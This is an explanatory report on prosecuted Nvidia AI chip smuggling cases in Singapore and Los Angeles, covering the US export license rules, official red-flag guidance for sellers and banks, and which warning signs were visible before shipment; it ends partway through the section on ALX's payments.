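# Warning signs in prosecuted AI chip smuggling cases

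## How AI chips are sold, controlled and checked

AI chip smuggling is the delivery of restricted computer chips to a country or company without the US government permission that the law requires. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images and now do most of the computing needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a California company, designs the chips in these cases, including the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. They are usually shipped inside AI servers, computers built around several GPUs.

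Since October 2022 the United States has required an export license, which is government permission for a specific item and buyer, to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rule. Smugglers usually evade it through diversion, in which a buyer declares one user or country and the goods go to another. Since February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore, the United States and Taiwan have charged people with diverting chips and servers, most of them allegedly bound for China. Most of the charges are unproven. The alleged conduct goes back to 2022, and an AI chip prosecution may also have been filed under seal in 2024, since US courts can keep an indictment secret until an arrest.

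In each of these cases, the warning signs that a seller, bank or government could have noticed before the goods moved depended first on which documents the sale produced and who kept them.

### One server and its papers

Take an imaginary order. A company in Kuala Lumpur wants a server with eight H100s and buys it through a reseller in California.

Nvidia designs the GPUs and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It then sells them to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which add processors, memory, networking and cooling. Both companies in this first sale keep the order, the invoice and the GPUs' serial numbers, so Nvidia can tell which server maker bought a given chip. It may also know whose data center the chip was meant for, depending on how much the server maker tells it. The server maker also keeps a serial number for the finished machine.

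Server makers sell directly to large customers and to many others through distributors and resellers. The Kuala Lumpur company sends its reseller a purchase order with the configuration, quantity, price, billing address and delivery address. The reseller then places its own order with the server maker. This second order may name the reseller instead of the buyer, so the server maker may not learn who the buyer is. An end-user statement is meant to fill this gap. In it, the buyer names the end user (the organization that will operate the server) and says where the server will be installed.

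In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS suggests that sellers ask a new customer for its business license, line of business, website and the location of its headquarters and any ultimate parent company. It also suggests asking whether the customer will use the goods itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run such servers, ideally confirmed by a visit or an independent auditor. These steps are advisory, so a seller that collected none of this information did not break the rules by that alone, but it left far fewer records for anyone to check later.

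The next company involved is the freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others. It holds the commercial invoice, the packing list and the air waybill, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. Together these list the shipper, the consignee (the party receiving the goods), the route, the weight and the number of boxes. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its forwarder also files Electronic Export Information, an online declaration to the US government that lists the consignee, destination, value, export classification and either a license number or the ground for shipping without one. So the government normally has at least one record of the sale before the goods leave.

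That filing covers only exports from the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia is declared to customs in those two places, but not in the United States. The filing also doesn't cover the most important leg, a second flight from Malaysia to China.

A bank handling a wire transfer can see who paid, from which account, how much, and perhaps a short memo, but not the delivery address. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a bank may see such a payment either because the exporter banks there or because it relays money between two other banks. A bank that finances the sale sees more. Under a letter of credit, for instance, the bank promises to pay once the seller presents agreed documents. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, wrote in a joint notice with BIS that banks in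 trade finance may have access to end-use certificates, export documents and contracts (*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2023).

The data center comes last. The end user's contract with it for space and power should exist well before delivery, so a seller can ask to see it before shipping. Delivery receipts and later support requests for the server come too late to stop the first shipment.

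No party in this chain routinely has all the information about a sale. The reseller knows the promised destination, the bank knows the payer, and US customs knows the declared consignee. A mismatch between the payer and the end user can go unnoticed for months because each is recorded in a different office.

### Why the license rules treated Malaysia and China differently

BIS released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, aimed at China and covering the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to put the chips just below the controls' threshold (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). A year later, BIS based the threshold on a chip's total processing performance and performance density instead, so the controls covered the A800 and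 H800 too.

The later rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and also extended the license requirement for advanced chips to more countries. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D contains those that raise particular concerns, with separate columns for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Under the rule, sending an advanced chip to a country in any of these columns required a license, unless the country also belonged to one of two groups of closer partners. BIS would presume approval for most of the newly added countries, and denial for China and the rest of D:5.

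BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China and Vietnam in group D, but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The California reseller could therefore ship its server to Kuala Lumpur without a license. Shipping the same server to Shenzhen required a license, which BIS expected to refuse.

US export controls still apply after goods leave the country, including when they are reexported, or shipped from one foreign country to another. A server that lawfully reached Malaysia still needed a license before it could go on to China. A seller that knew of a plan to send it there without one could not legally go ahead with the sale.

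Whether a sale needed a license also depended on who owned the buyer. From 17 November 2023, a sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a license wherever the company was located, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. A Chinese company therefore could not legally avoid the license by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. This ownership requirement did not yet exist at the time of conduct alleged in 2022 and most of 2023.

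In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to close the geographical gap with its AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide license system that exempted 18 partner countries. Malaysia and Singapore were not exempt, and the rule would have applied to them from 15 May. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, interpreted the announcement as a return to the rules of December 2024, with sales allowed to many destinations and strict controls for China and the other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

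Some people seem to have thought that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed, and in May 2026 BIS had to explain that it had stayed in force throughout. According to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, the best US chips may have been reaching Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. One industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. A Chinese parent company is therefore ambiguous evidence in sales made after May 2025, because a seller that saw the buyer had one may have ignored the law or may have believed in good faith that the requirement no longer applied.

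US rules on chip exports to China both tightened and loosened during 2025. BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December the government announced that it would allow exports of the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy the next month, replacing the presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. At the end of 2025, H100s, H200s and the newer B200s and B300s all still needed a license for China. BIS did not add Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the destination rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

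### What officials told sellers and banks to look for

When a sale needs no license, the companies involved do much of the checking. Official guidance lists circumstances, called red flags, that should make them stop and ask questions.

The oldest list, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, dates from March 1996. Its general flags could apply to almost any product: the customer has little business background, the goods do not fit the buyer's line of work (BIS's example is a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers), the buyer offers cash for something very expensive, the buyer refuses routine installation, the shipping route is odd, or a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination.

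A seller may take the customer's word, and has no general legal duty to investigate, unless there is a red flag. It must then inquire, and the sale can proceed if the explanation holds up. If the seller goes ahead without a good explanation, it risks being treated as having known about the violation. This rule could reward salespeople for asking few questions, since they would then see fewer red flags. BIS tries to counter that by warning companies not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them. Even so, the Congressional Research Service observes that the knowledge standard limits how far companies are liable for where their exports end up.

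BIS has added to its list of red flags several times. The October 2023 rule added five, mostly about chip factories and supercomputers. A flag added in December 2024 is more relevant to the smuggling cases. It covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as a shipment to a distributor that would never operate the equipment itself. BIS singles out advanced computing items as goods whose user the seller would typically know.

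Banks received their own series. FinCEN and BIS issued joint alerts on 28 June 2022 and 19 May 2023, both about Russia. The notice of 6 November 2023 was the first to go beyond Russia, and it names AI chips and GPUs among the technologies that deserve scrutiny. Several of its 13 flags concern things a bank is well placed to see:

- a customer paying far above the market price
- a last-minute change that moves a payment away from a country of concern and through another country or company
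- payments from companies at likely transshipment points, the places where goods change hands or planes on the way to somewhere else
- a trading or logistics company named as the ultimate consignee

FinCEN and BIS add that no single financial flag is necessarily a sign of wrongdoing.

A bank that suspects evasion must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN and keep its supporting records for five years. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, FinCEN found that banks had reported nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity after the two Russia alerts, and that BIS agents got leads from the reports. It is much harder to tell from public information whether the 2023 notice had similar results for AI chips. FinCEN's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, shows no later alert on the subject.

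BIS also issued its own guidance to banks on 9 October 2024, advising them to give heavy weight to a customer's presence on a list of restricted parties (BIS, 2024). According to the law firm Davis Polk, a bank may not finance a deal if it knows of a violation, and "knowledge" can include awareness that a violation is highly probable or a deliberate refusal to look. Financing a transaction despite red flags can meet that standard.

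Sellers had no list of warning signs written for AI chips until 13 May 2025, when BIS issued one with 11 flags. Some adapt older warning signs, such as a consignee with no business reason to want many GPUs, or a company with almost no presence online. Others are specific to the AI chip trade. BIS asks whether the data center can confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space, whether the installation address is known, and whether the supposed end user's address is really a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. It also advises checking whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the controls began.

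Some flags are much more informative than others. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, which must include many lawful AI companies founded since ChatGPT came out that November. Another applies to data center operators who cannot say where their electricity will come from, a much narrower group. BIS gives no weights or error rates for the flags, so a seller who finds three has little official guidance on how suspicious to be.

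The dates matter when judging what anyone should have noticed.

| Date | Guidance | Written for | Alleged conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | BIS know-your-customer list | Sellers and shippers | The whole period, from 2022 |
| June 2022, May 2023 | Joint alerts on Russia | Banks | None directly |
| November 2023 | FinCEN and BIS notice naming AI chips | Banks | From November 2023 |
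| October 2024 | BIS guidance on financing | Banks | From October 2024 |
| December 2024 | Added flag on uncertain end users | Sellers and shippers | From December 2024 |
| May 2025 | BIS guidance on advanced chips | Sellers and shippers | From mid-May 2025 |

Much of the alleged conduct came before BIS published its most useful list of warning signs in 2025. For example, prosecutors place the diversion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI. A seller in early 2024 had the general flags of 1996 and a duty to follow them up, but not BIS's later advice to ask a data center about its cooling. The seller could still have asked, and an unknown trading company ordering H100s is fairly similar to the general flags' example of a bakery ordering lasers. But it would be unfair to judge that seller against the 2025 list.

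### What counts as visible beforehand

Charging papers can mislead readers about what people could have seen at the time. Prosecutors write them after reading seized phones and interviewing witnesses, and earlier oddities look like warnings once the reader has seen a private message about fake paperwork.

A signal is a fact about a shipment, customer or payment that is more common in diversion than in lawful trade. A signal was visible beforehand if someone had it in ordinary records before the goods left, without needing a search warrant, a seized phone or a confession. Examples include a company's registration date and a wire transfer from an unrelated payer. A chat in which two people agree to relabel boxes doesn't qualify, even if it is strong evidence in court.

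False documents need more care. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur buyer gives the seller a forged letter from a real data center. The letter looks fine, but the data center knows it has no such customer, so the seller could discover the forgery beforehand with a phone call. If the data center were in on the scheme, its answer would be worthless, and only another check, perhaps a site visit, could help.

A record is early enough only if it existed before the shipment in question left. When a buyer placed many orders, a record made after the first shipment left is too late for that shipment but may still be early enough for the next.

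Each case ends with a short record in a fixed form. This is how it would look for the imaginary buyer, with invented details:

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer registered seven weeks before its first order | Customer | Company registry; the reseller, if it asked | 8 January 2024 | Registry entry |
| Deposit came from an unrelated company in Hong Kong | Payment | Reseller and its bank | 4 March 2024 | Indictment, unproven |
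| Installation address was a forwarder's warehouse | Shipment | Reseller and forwarder | 26 February 2024 | Indictment, unproven |

The third column shows who could have known each fact. "The reseller, if it asked" is a weaker finding than "the reseller", and a fact held only by a foreign registry or a bank was no use to a seller who never received it. The last column separates what an independent record confirms from what only prosecutors allege.

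## Singapore: servers bought by local companies and sent to Malaysia

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip that companies were exporting servers, possibly with Nvidia chips inside, to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown final destination. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip did not come from any foreign government. The police and Singapore Customs opened an investigation in February 2025, carried out raids and arrested three men.

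A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and popular AI assistant, and US officials were asking whether it had obtained restricted chips through middlemen in Singapore. A law firm's note on the legal directory Chambers, *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, says the raids followed press reports about such middlemen. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained restricted products from Singapore.

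Knowing who the informant was would help show whether warning signs work. A tip from a bank employee who had noticed odd payments would be evidence that they do, but a tip from a business partner with a grudge would not.

### From the tip-off to eleven defendants

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming with one count of fraud each. The first charges did not name the server suppliers, but a week later prosecutors identified them as Dell and Super Micro and brought a second charge against each man. By then investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were asking banks for statements, according to *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025).

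The prosecution treats two sets of purchases separately. Wei and Woon are accused over servers that the Aperia group, whose Singapore technology companies include a cloud business, bought. Li is accused over servers bought in 2023 in the name of a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In court on 13 March, prosecutors put the amounts at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li, as Devaraj reported in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (2025). Both figures are early estimates, and the prosecution has since added to the charges.

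More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged the next defendant, Aperia's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. In July they added money laundering charges against all three and named the Taiwanese company Asus as another supplier. They also charged four companies: Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II), A-Speed Infotech and Luxuriate Your Life. The charges against the Aperia executives now cover November 2023 to February 2025, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026).

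In mid-November 2026, prosecutors extended the case to Aperia's alleged customers. They brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, the director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud.

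That makes five people and six companies. All the charges are unproven.

| Defendant | Role | Charges | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia group | 11, for fraud and money laundering | Contesting all charges |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia group | Fraud and money laundering | Charged; no plea by 1 July 2026 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | Fraud and money laundering | Charged; no plea by 1 July 2026 |
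| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud, fraudulent trading, misuse of a bank account | Charged; no plea by 1 July 2026 |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41, over the alleged proceeds of fraud | Charged in November 2026 |
| Three Aperia companies | Buyers of the servers | Eight counts of fraud in total | Contesting all charges |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of the servers | False representation | Charged in July 2026 |
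| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyers from Aperia | Linked to the charges against Shi | Charged by November 2026 |

Lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies announced a few days later that their clients would fight the charges, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

### Why the charge is fraud

None of the charges is for exporting goods without a license, although some coverage calls this a smuggling prosecution. The license requirement comes from US law. Singapore's foreign minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country enforces export controls agreed between countries, but has no legal duty to enforce those that one country imposes alone (The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* quotes the exchange). A shipment can therefore break the US rule without breaking any export law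 in Singapore.

Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore wherever the goods go. Wei, Woon and Lim are charged under the Penal Code's sections on criminal conspiracy and fraud. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The alleged victims are the server makers, who were presumably paid in full, so their loss was the chance to refuse the sale or apply for a license with accurate information about the buyer.

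Prosecutors describe the false statements in slightly different ways:

- Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers.
- The earlier charges against Wei and Woon say they promised that nobody except the authorized consignee or end users would receive the servers.
- Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. According to the July 2026 charges, Li also claimed to be an employee of the company, and said it would keep the servers and lease them to other companies.

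On this theory, prosecutors do not seem to need to prove that any server reached China. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, as police allege, it was not their end user, even if all of them are still in Malaysia. A conviction would then establish diversion to an undeclared user, but not which country the servers ended up in.

The defense may have more room to argue about what "end user" means, since in ordinary speech it could be either the cloud company that runs the servers or the customers who use the computing power. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei's lawyers have pointed to "regulatory flux" and the difficulty of complying with several countries' rules at once. The US rules did change in November 2023, just as the alleged conduct began. That might explain confusion about licenses or renting out computing power, but it's less clear how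 it would explain selling the servers themselves after promising to keep them.

The suppliers' files are important evidence because they should contain the statements and any questions the suppliers asked. Singapore has had trouble getting them from Super Micro. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says the company gave limited cooperation, and that Singapore has repeatedly asked US authorities for help since July 2025 with little result. So it isn't publicly known how closely Super Micro checked either buyer.

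### What the suppliers could have checked

The name Luxuriate Your Life is only a weak warning sign for a company buying AI servers, since plenty of lawful companies have odd names or have changed their line of business. A profile from the Singapore company registry would have been a better check. The registry sells one for any local company, showing when it was set up and its paid-up capital, declared activities, officers and shareholders, and Super Micro could have bought it before accepting the order. A profile showing a company set up a few months earlier with a token amount of capital would be a serious warning, while one showing ten years of computer leasing would not. The police accounts of the case do not include these details for Luxuriate Your Life or the Aperia companies, so it is unclear whether their profiles would have raised suspicion.

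The registry might also have helped a seller check Li's role. Prosecutors say Li controlled the company while posing as an employee. If so, a seller could have compared the contact's name with the listed officers and asked who had authority to sign. Ownership was harder to check. Prosecutors told the court that Li and Li's wife were closely associated with a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) of a company in the case. A registry search would show the nominee's name, but not necessarily the actual owner's.

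The alleged plan to lease out the servers was another reason to ask questions, because a company that leases whole machines to others may not be the one operating them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Luxuriate Your Life was the end user. Super Micro was allegedly told of the leasing plan in November 2023 and could have asked who the customers were and where the servers would be located, which a company with US$140 million of servers on order should have been able to answer.

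Order size is a more useful warning sign when compared with the space and power a buyer has. Aperia International allegedly resold 917 servers. Dividing US$250 million by 917 gives about US$273,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight high-end GPUs, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same machines. Such servers draw around 10 kilowatts each, so 917 of them would need about 9 megawatts before cooling. At the same price, Li's US$140 million would have bought roughly 500 servers, which would need about 5 megawatts.

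Few companies have that much suitable data center space without arranging it in advance, so a supplier could have asked to see the contract or called the data center. Aperia's capacity is not public, so outsiders can't compare it with the space the servers needed. Splitting the purchases between Dell, Super Micro and Asus would also have made the total look smaller to each supplier. Nvidia could have added up the orders if it knew who the customer was.

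The shipment to Malaysia also left records. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the companies under investigation exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers never entered the Singapore market. The forwarder must have known about the shipment on to Malaysia, and investigators are now comparing the companies' Singapore declarations with foreign records. A seller who delivered to Singapore might never have seen the paperwork for the onward shipment.

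Even a seller who knew the servers were going to Malaysia would have had only a weak warning sign, since the chips needed no license to go there at the time and a Singapore company may well rent data center space across the border. Buying through Singapore for use elsewhere was also normal. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year the company reported in February 2025, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, but Singapore's government put physical deliveries to the country at less than 1% of the company's revenue. Treating every such sale as suspicious would have flagged a large part of Nvidia's business.

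The alleged resales are a much better signal. If Superphi and NJ Global Financial paid for the servers by bank transfer, Aperia International's bank would have seen up to 41 incoming payments from two companies, in amounts that matched hardware purchases. Such payments are normal for a distributor but strange for a company that has told its suppliers it will use the servers itself. But the bank would have noticed the contradiction only if it also had the end-user statement, for example because it was financing the purchases.

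### The dividend, the bonus and the house

Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that Wei was believed to have received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company in the case. Neither payment seems to have been publicly known before the investigation. The company's accounts and the banks' records would have included them, but the payment dates are not public, and investigators were still collecting bank statements a week before the hearing.

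An earlier sign was the purchase of a bungalow between July and October 2024, at least four months before the arrests. Wei is accused of using more than S$38 million (just under US$30 million) of criminal proceeds to buy it. The banks, lawyers and land registry involved would have known about the purchase at the time. Wei also allegedly received more than S$5 million in two bank accounts that year. Prosecutors say S$3.2 million of that money came from crime.

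It's hard to see how a server maker could have used any of this. The owner of a fast-growing cloud company may take a large dividend and buy an expensive house, and GPU sellers did well in 2024. A bank had more reason to ask where the money came from, but profits arrive after sales, so these payments could only have helped to stop later shipments.

Prosecutors also say that on 19 June 2024, seven months after the alleged statements to Super Micro, Li accessed a corporate account at OCBC, a Singapore bank, without authorization, in order to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. This may not have been a useful warning sign either. If Li had a valid login, the bank may have seen nothing unusual, and it isn't clear whether any servers were still waiting to ship by then.

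### Why Aperia was harder to flag

Aperia looked like a natural customer for AI servers. It had a chief executive, a finance chief and a head of sales, and Nvidia had accepted its cloud business as a partner, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Aperia would not have shown most of the general warning signs BIS had published by 2023, because it had a business background, the product fitted its line of work, and large orders were plausible. A Dell salesperson could have assumed from the Nvidia partnership that someone else had already done the checks.

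Luxuriate Your Life would have had to explain much more, because the police accounts don't describe an established computing business and its main contact allegedly lied about working there. A basic review might have stopped that sale, or at least delayed it until the company produced a data center contract.

A supplier needed to know whether Aperia's servers were where the company had said they would be. No document from before the first order could settle that, because a real cloud company can supply a genuine website, accounts and data center contract and still resell the machines. But the alleged purchases went on for about 15 months. After the first delivery, a supplier could have asked to see the servers running, checked their serial numbers on site, and held back the next order until it had done so. These checks would have come too late to stop the first batch, but in time for most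 of the later ones.

Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns that equipment had been moved without authorization, according to another summary of the Bloomberg report, ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026). The arrests took place that same month, so Dell may have been reacting to the police. ServerNews adds that Nvidia had removed Aperia from its partner list by the time of Wei's arrest. If Nvidia acted on its own suspicions, it had a warning before the case became public, but the date and reason for the removal are not known.

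### Where the servers went

Singapore has officially confirmed the servers' route only as far as Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination. In November 2026 the ministry still said that police had been trying to establish the onward route using records from other countries.

Bloomberg found evidence that a small number of Aperia's servers reached China. According to Chinese government filings, Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing or its subsidiary pledged 193 servers at a Shanghai data center as security for loans. They included 22 Dell servers with Nvidia H800s, which a person familiar with the purchase told Bloomberg that Aperia had bought. Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng got them. Even if all 22 were among the 917 servers in the charges against Shi, they would be just over 2% of the total.

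Even less is known about the servers in Li's case, but press reports link Li to a wider trade in Nvidia chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says Li was deeply involved in Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 and Singapore is still investigating it.

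If Bloomberg's source is right, the H800s in Aperia's order were also a possible warning sign. A Singapore cloud company could lawfully buy the faster H100, so Dell had reason to ask why Aperia wanted the slower model made for China. There could be an innocent reason, because sellers may have had unwanted H800s to offer cheaply outside China after the United States restricted that chip too, in November 2023. The date of Aperia's purchase would help show whether this explains the order, but it has not been made public.

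### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life's contact was allegedly not an employee | Customer | Super Micro, if it checked | November 2023 | Charges, unproven |
| Luxuriate Your Life named as end user but planning to lease out the servers | Customer | Super Micro | November 2023 | Charges, unproven |
| Luxuriate Your Life's age, capital and registered activity | Customer | Company registry; Super Micro, if it asked | Before the order | Details not public |
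| Aperia International resold 917 servers | Customer and payment | Aperia International, its two buyers and probably their banks | Not public | Charges, unproven |
| Aperia's orders too large for its data center space | Customer | Suppliers, if they asked | From November 2023 | Capacity not public |
| Aperia ordered H800s, a model made for China | Customer | Dell | Not public | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
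| Servers sent on from Singapore to Malaysia | Shipment | Forwarder; Singapore Customs | Not public; before February 2025 | Ministry of Home Affairs |

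## Los Angeles: two computer resellers shipping to Malaysia and Singapore

In Singapore, the buyers were accused of lying, and the server makers had a chance to check on them. Two cases from the suburbs east of Los Angeles involve American resellers operating between the manufacturer and the overseas buyer. ALX Solutions, in El Monte, and Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, bought restricted Nvidia hardware inside the United States, where a sale needs no export license. Prosecutors say they then exported it to Malaysia and Singapore, on its way to China.

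A reseller normally knows the customer better than anyone else in the chain, but that is no protection if the reseller is part of the scheme. Useful records would then have to come from the server maker that supplied the reseller, the reseller's bank, the freight forwarder or the US government. The two cases differ most on money.

### The charges against three people

Federal agents arrested Shiwei Yang on 2 August 2025, and Chuan Geng surrendered the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the two used their company, ALX, to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a license between October 2022 and July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reports that the chips listed in the complaint include H100s. Both defendants are charged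 under the Export Control Reform Act and face up to 20 years in prison. At their first hearing, a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang. Neither entered a plea that day, and the charges are unproven.

The Earthmade case came more than a year later. A grand jury indicted the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026, and the indictment became public after Lui's arrest on 1 October, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) puts the value of the servers at more than $300 million. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling goods out of the country, and conspiracy to launder money. The two conspiracy counts carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the smuggling count up to 10.

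When last reported, Lui had been charged and was awaiting arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant is asked for a plea. The summary of *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) wrongly refers to a Super Micro contractor's "conviction", although the article itself is about Lui's indictment. *US alleges California man smuggled export-controlled servers to China* (Singh, 2026) correctly describes an arrest on federal charges.

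An FBI assistant director said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but accounts of the indictment mention only a buyer based in China. The buyer's identity could matter a great deal for national security, but it has little effect on which warning signs a bank or server maker in California could have noticed.

### Twenty-one shipments to freight companies

Prosecutors say ALX sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 before it, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Investigators relied on export records, business records and company websites. Anyone who had a recipient's name could have looked up its website and seen that the company ships goods for others.

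Shipping papers can lawfully name a freight forwarder, and this is unremarkable if they also name a separate final recipient. A US export filing has separate entries for the intermediate consignee, which handles the goods in transit, and the ultimate consignee, which receives them. A lawful sale to a university in Singapore might list a forwarder as the intermediate consignee and the university as the ultimate consignee. Even a forwarder named as the ultimate consignee can have an honest explanation, because some logistics companies act as the official importer of computer equipment for a foreign owner. But since 1996, long before ALX existed, BIS has told exporters to treat a forwarder named as the final recipient as a red flag.

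The innocent explanation is harder to believe for 21 such shipments, because a reseller with that much business abroad would normally have some customers with their own premises. ALX may also have made more ordinary shipments that prosecutors had no reason to mention. A complete list of its exports would show whether the 21 were typical.

The order papers also seem to conflict with the shipments. According to Tech.az, ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that they were for customers in Singapore and Japan. The declaration left out Malaysia, where prosecutors say some of the 21 shipments went, and included Japan, which is not among the destinations they list. Super Micro had the order papers and the US government had the export filings, so neither would have noticed the difference from its own files.

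Super Micro could have closed this gap fairly easily. ALX kept buying for almost a year, so after the first delivery Super Micro could have asked for the air waybill and a receipt from the customer before filling the next order. It could also have contacted the customers directly. Resellers tend to resist that because they worry the manufacturer will take their business, but a manufacturer can promise not to and still insist on confirmation.

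Super Micro had some reason to question ALX itself. The complaint says ALX was founded shortly after the license requirement began in October 2022, so it was at most about ten months old when the reported H100 purchases started. PC Gamer describes it as a three-person operation. A salesperson might have wondered why a company in Japan would order Super Micro's products through a reseller that small in El Monte instead of from Super Micro or a distributor closer to home. GPUs were scarce in 2023, and buyers went to anyone who had some. That could reasonably explain buying from a reseller with its own stock, but it is a weaker explanation here because ALX was getting the chips from Super Micro.

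The company's age is weak evidence by itself, because many honest resellers opened during the AI boom. BIS first advised sellers to compare a customer's founding date with the start of the controls in May 2025, after all the reported purchases from Super Micro.

### What ALX declared in December 2024

Prosecutors single out the December 2024 shipment because of its label, but their announcement is muddled about how the label was false. It says ALX "falsely labeled that it was sending GPUs subject to federal laws and regulations", and then that the shipment did contain GPUs that needed a license for China. Presumably ALX described the contents as something less restricted, either a different product or the right product with the wrong export classification.

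If ALX named a different product, a customs officer would have had to open a box or compare the declaration with the manufacturer's invoice to detect it. If ALX named the right chip but gave the wrong classification, a computer could have caught the error from the filing alone by checking the chip's model against a list.

The false label would also have weakened any search of the government's export data. An analyst could sensibly search for companies founded after October 2022 that were sending advanced GPUs to freight forwarders, but would miss any shipment the exporter had declared as something else. The search might still have picked up some of the earlier shipments, and that history would have been a reason to open the boxes in December.

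A week before the case was announced, agents searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones. Prosecutors say they found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade the law. These messages may be the strongest evidence of intent, but nobody outside the company could have read them before the search. The shipping and payment records would have looked odd even without them.

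### Why the payer matters more than the consignee

According to prosecutors, ALX received no payments from the companies it supposedly exported the goods to. Instead, it received many payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a company in China in January 2024. That was enough to buy three or four servers at the price Earthmade allegedly agreed to that month.

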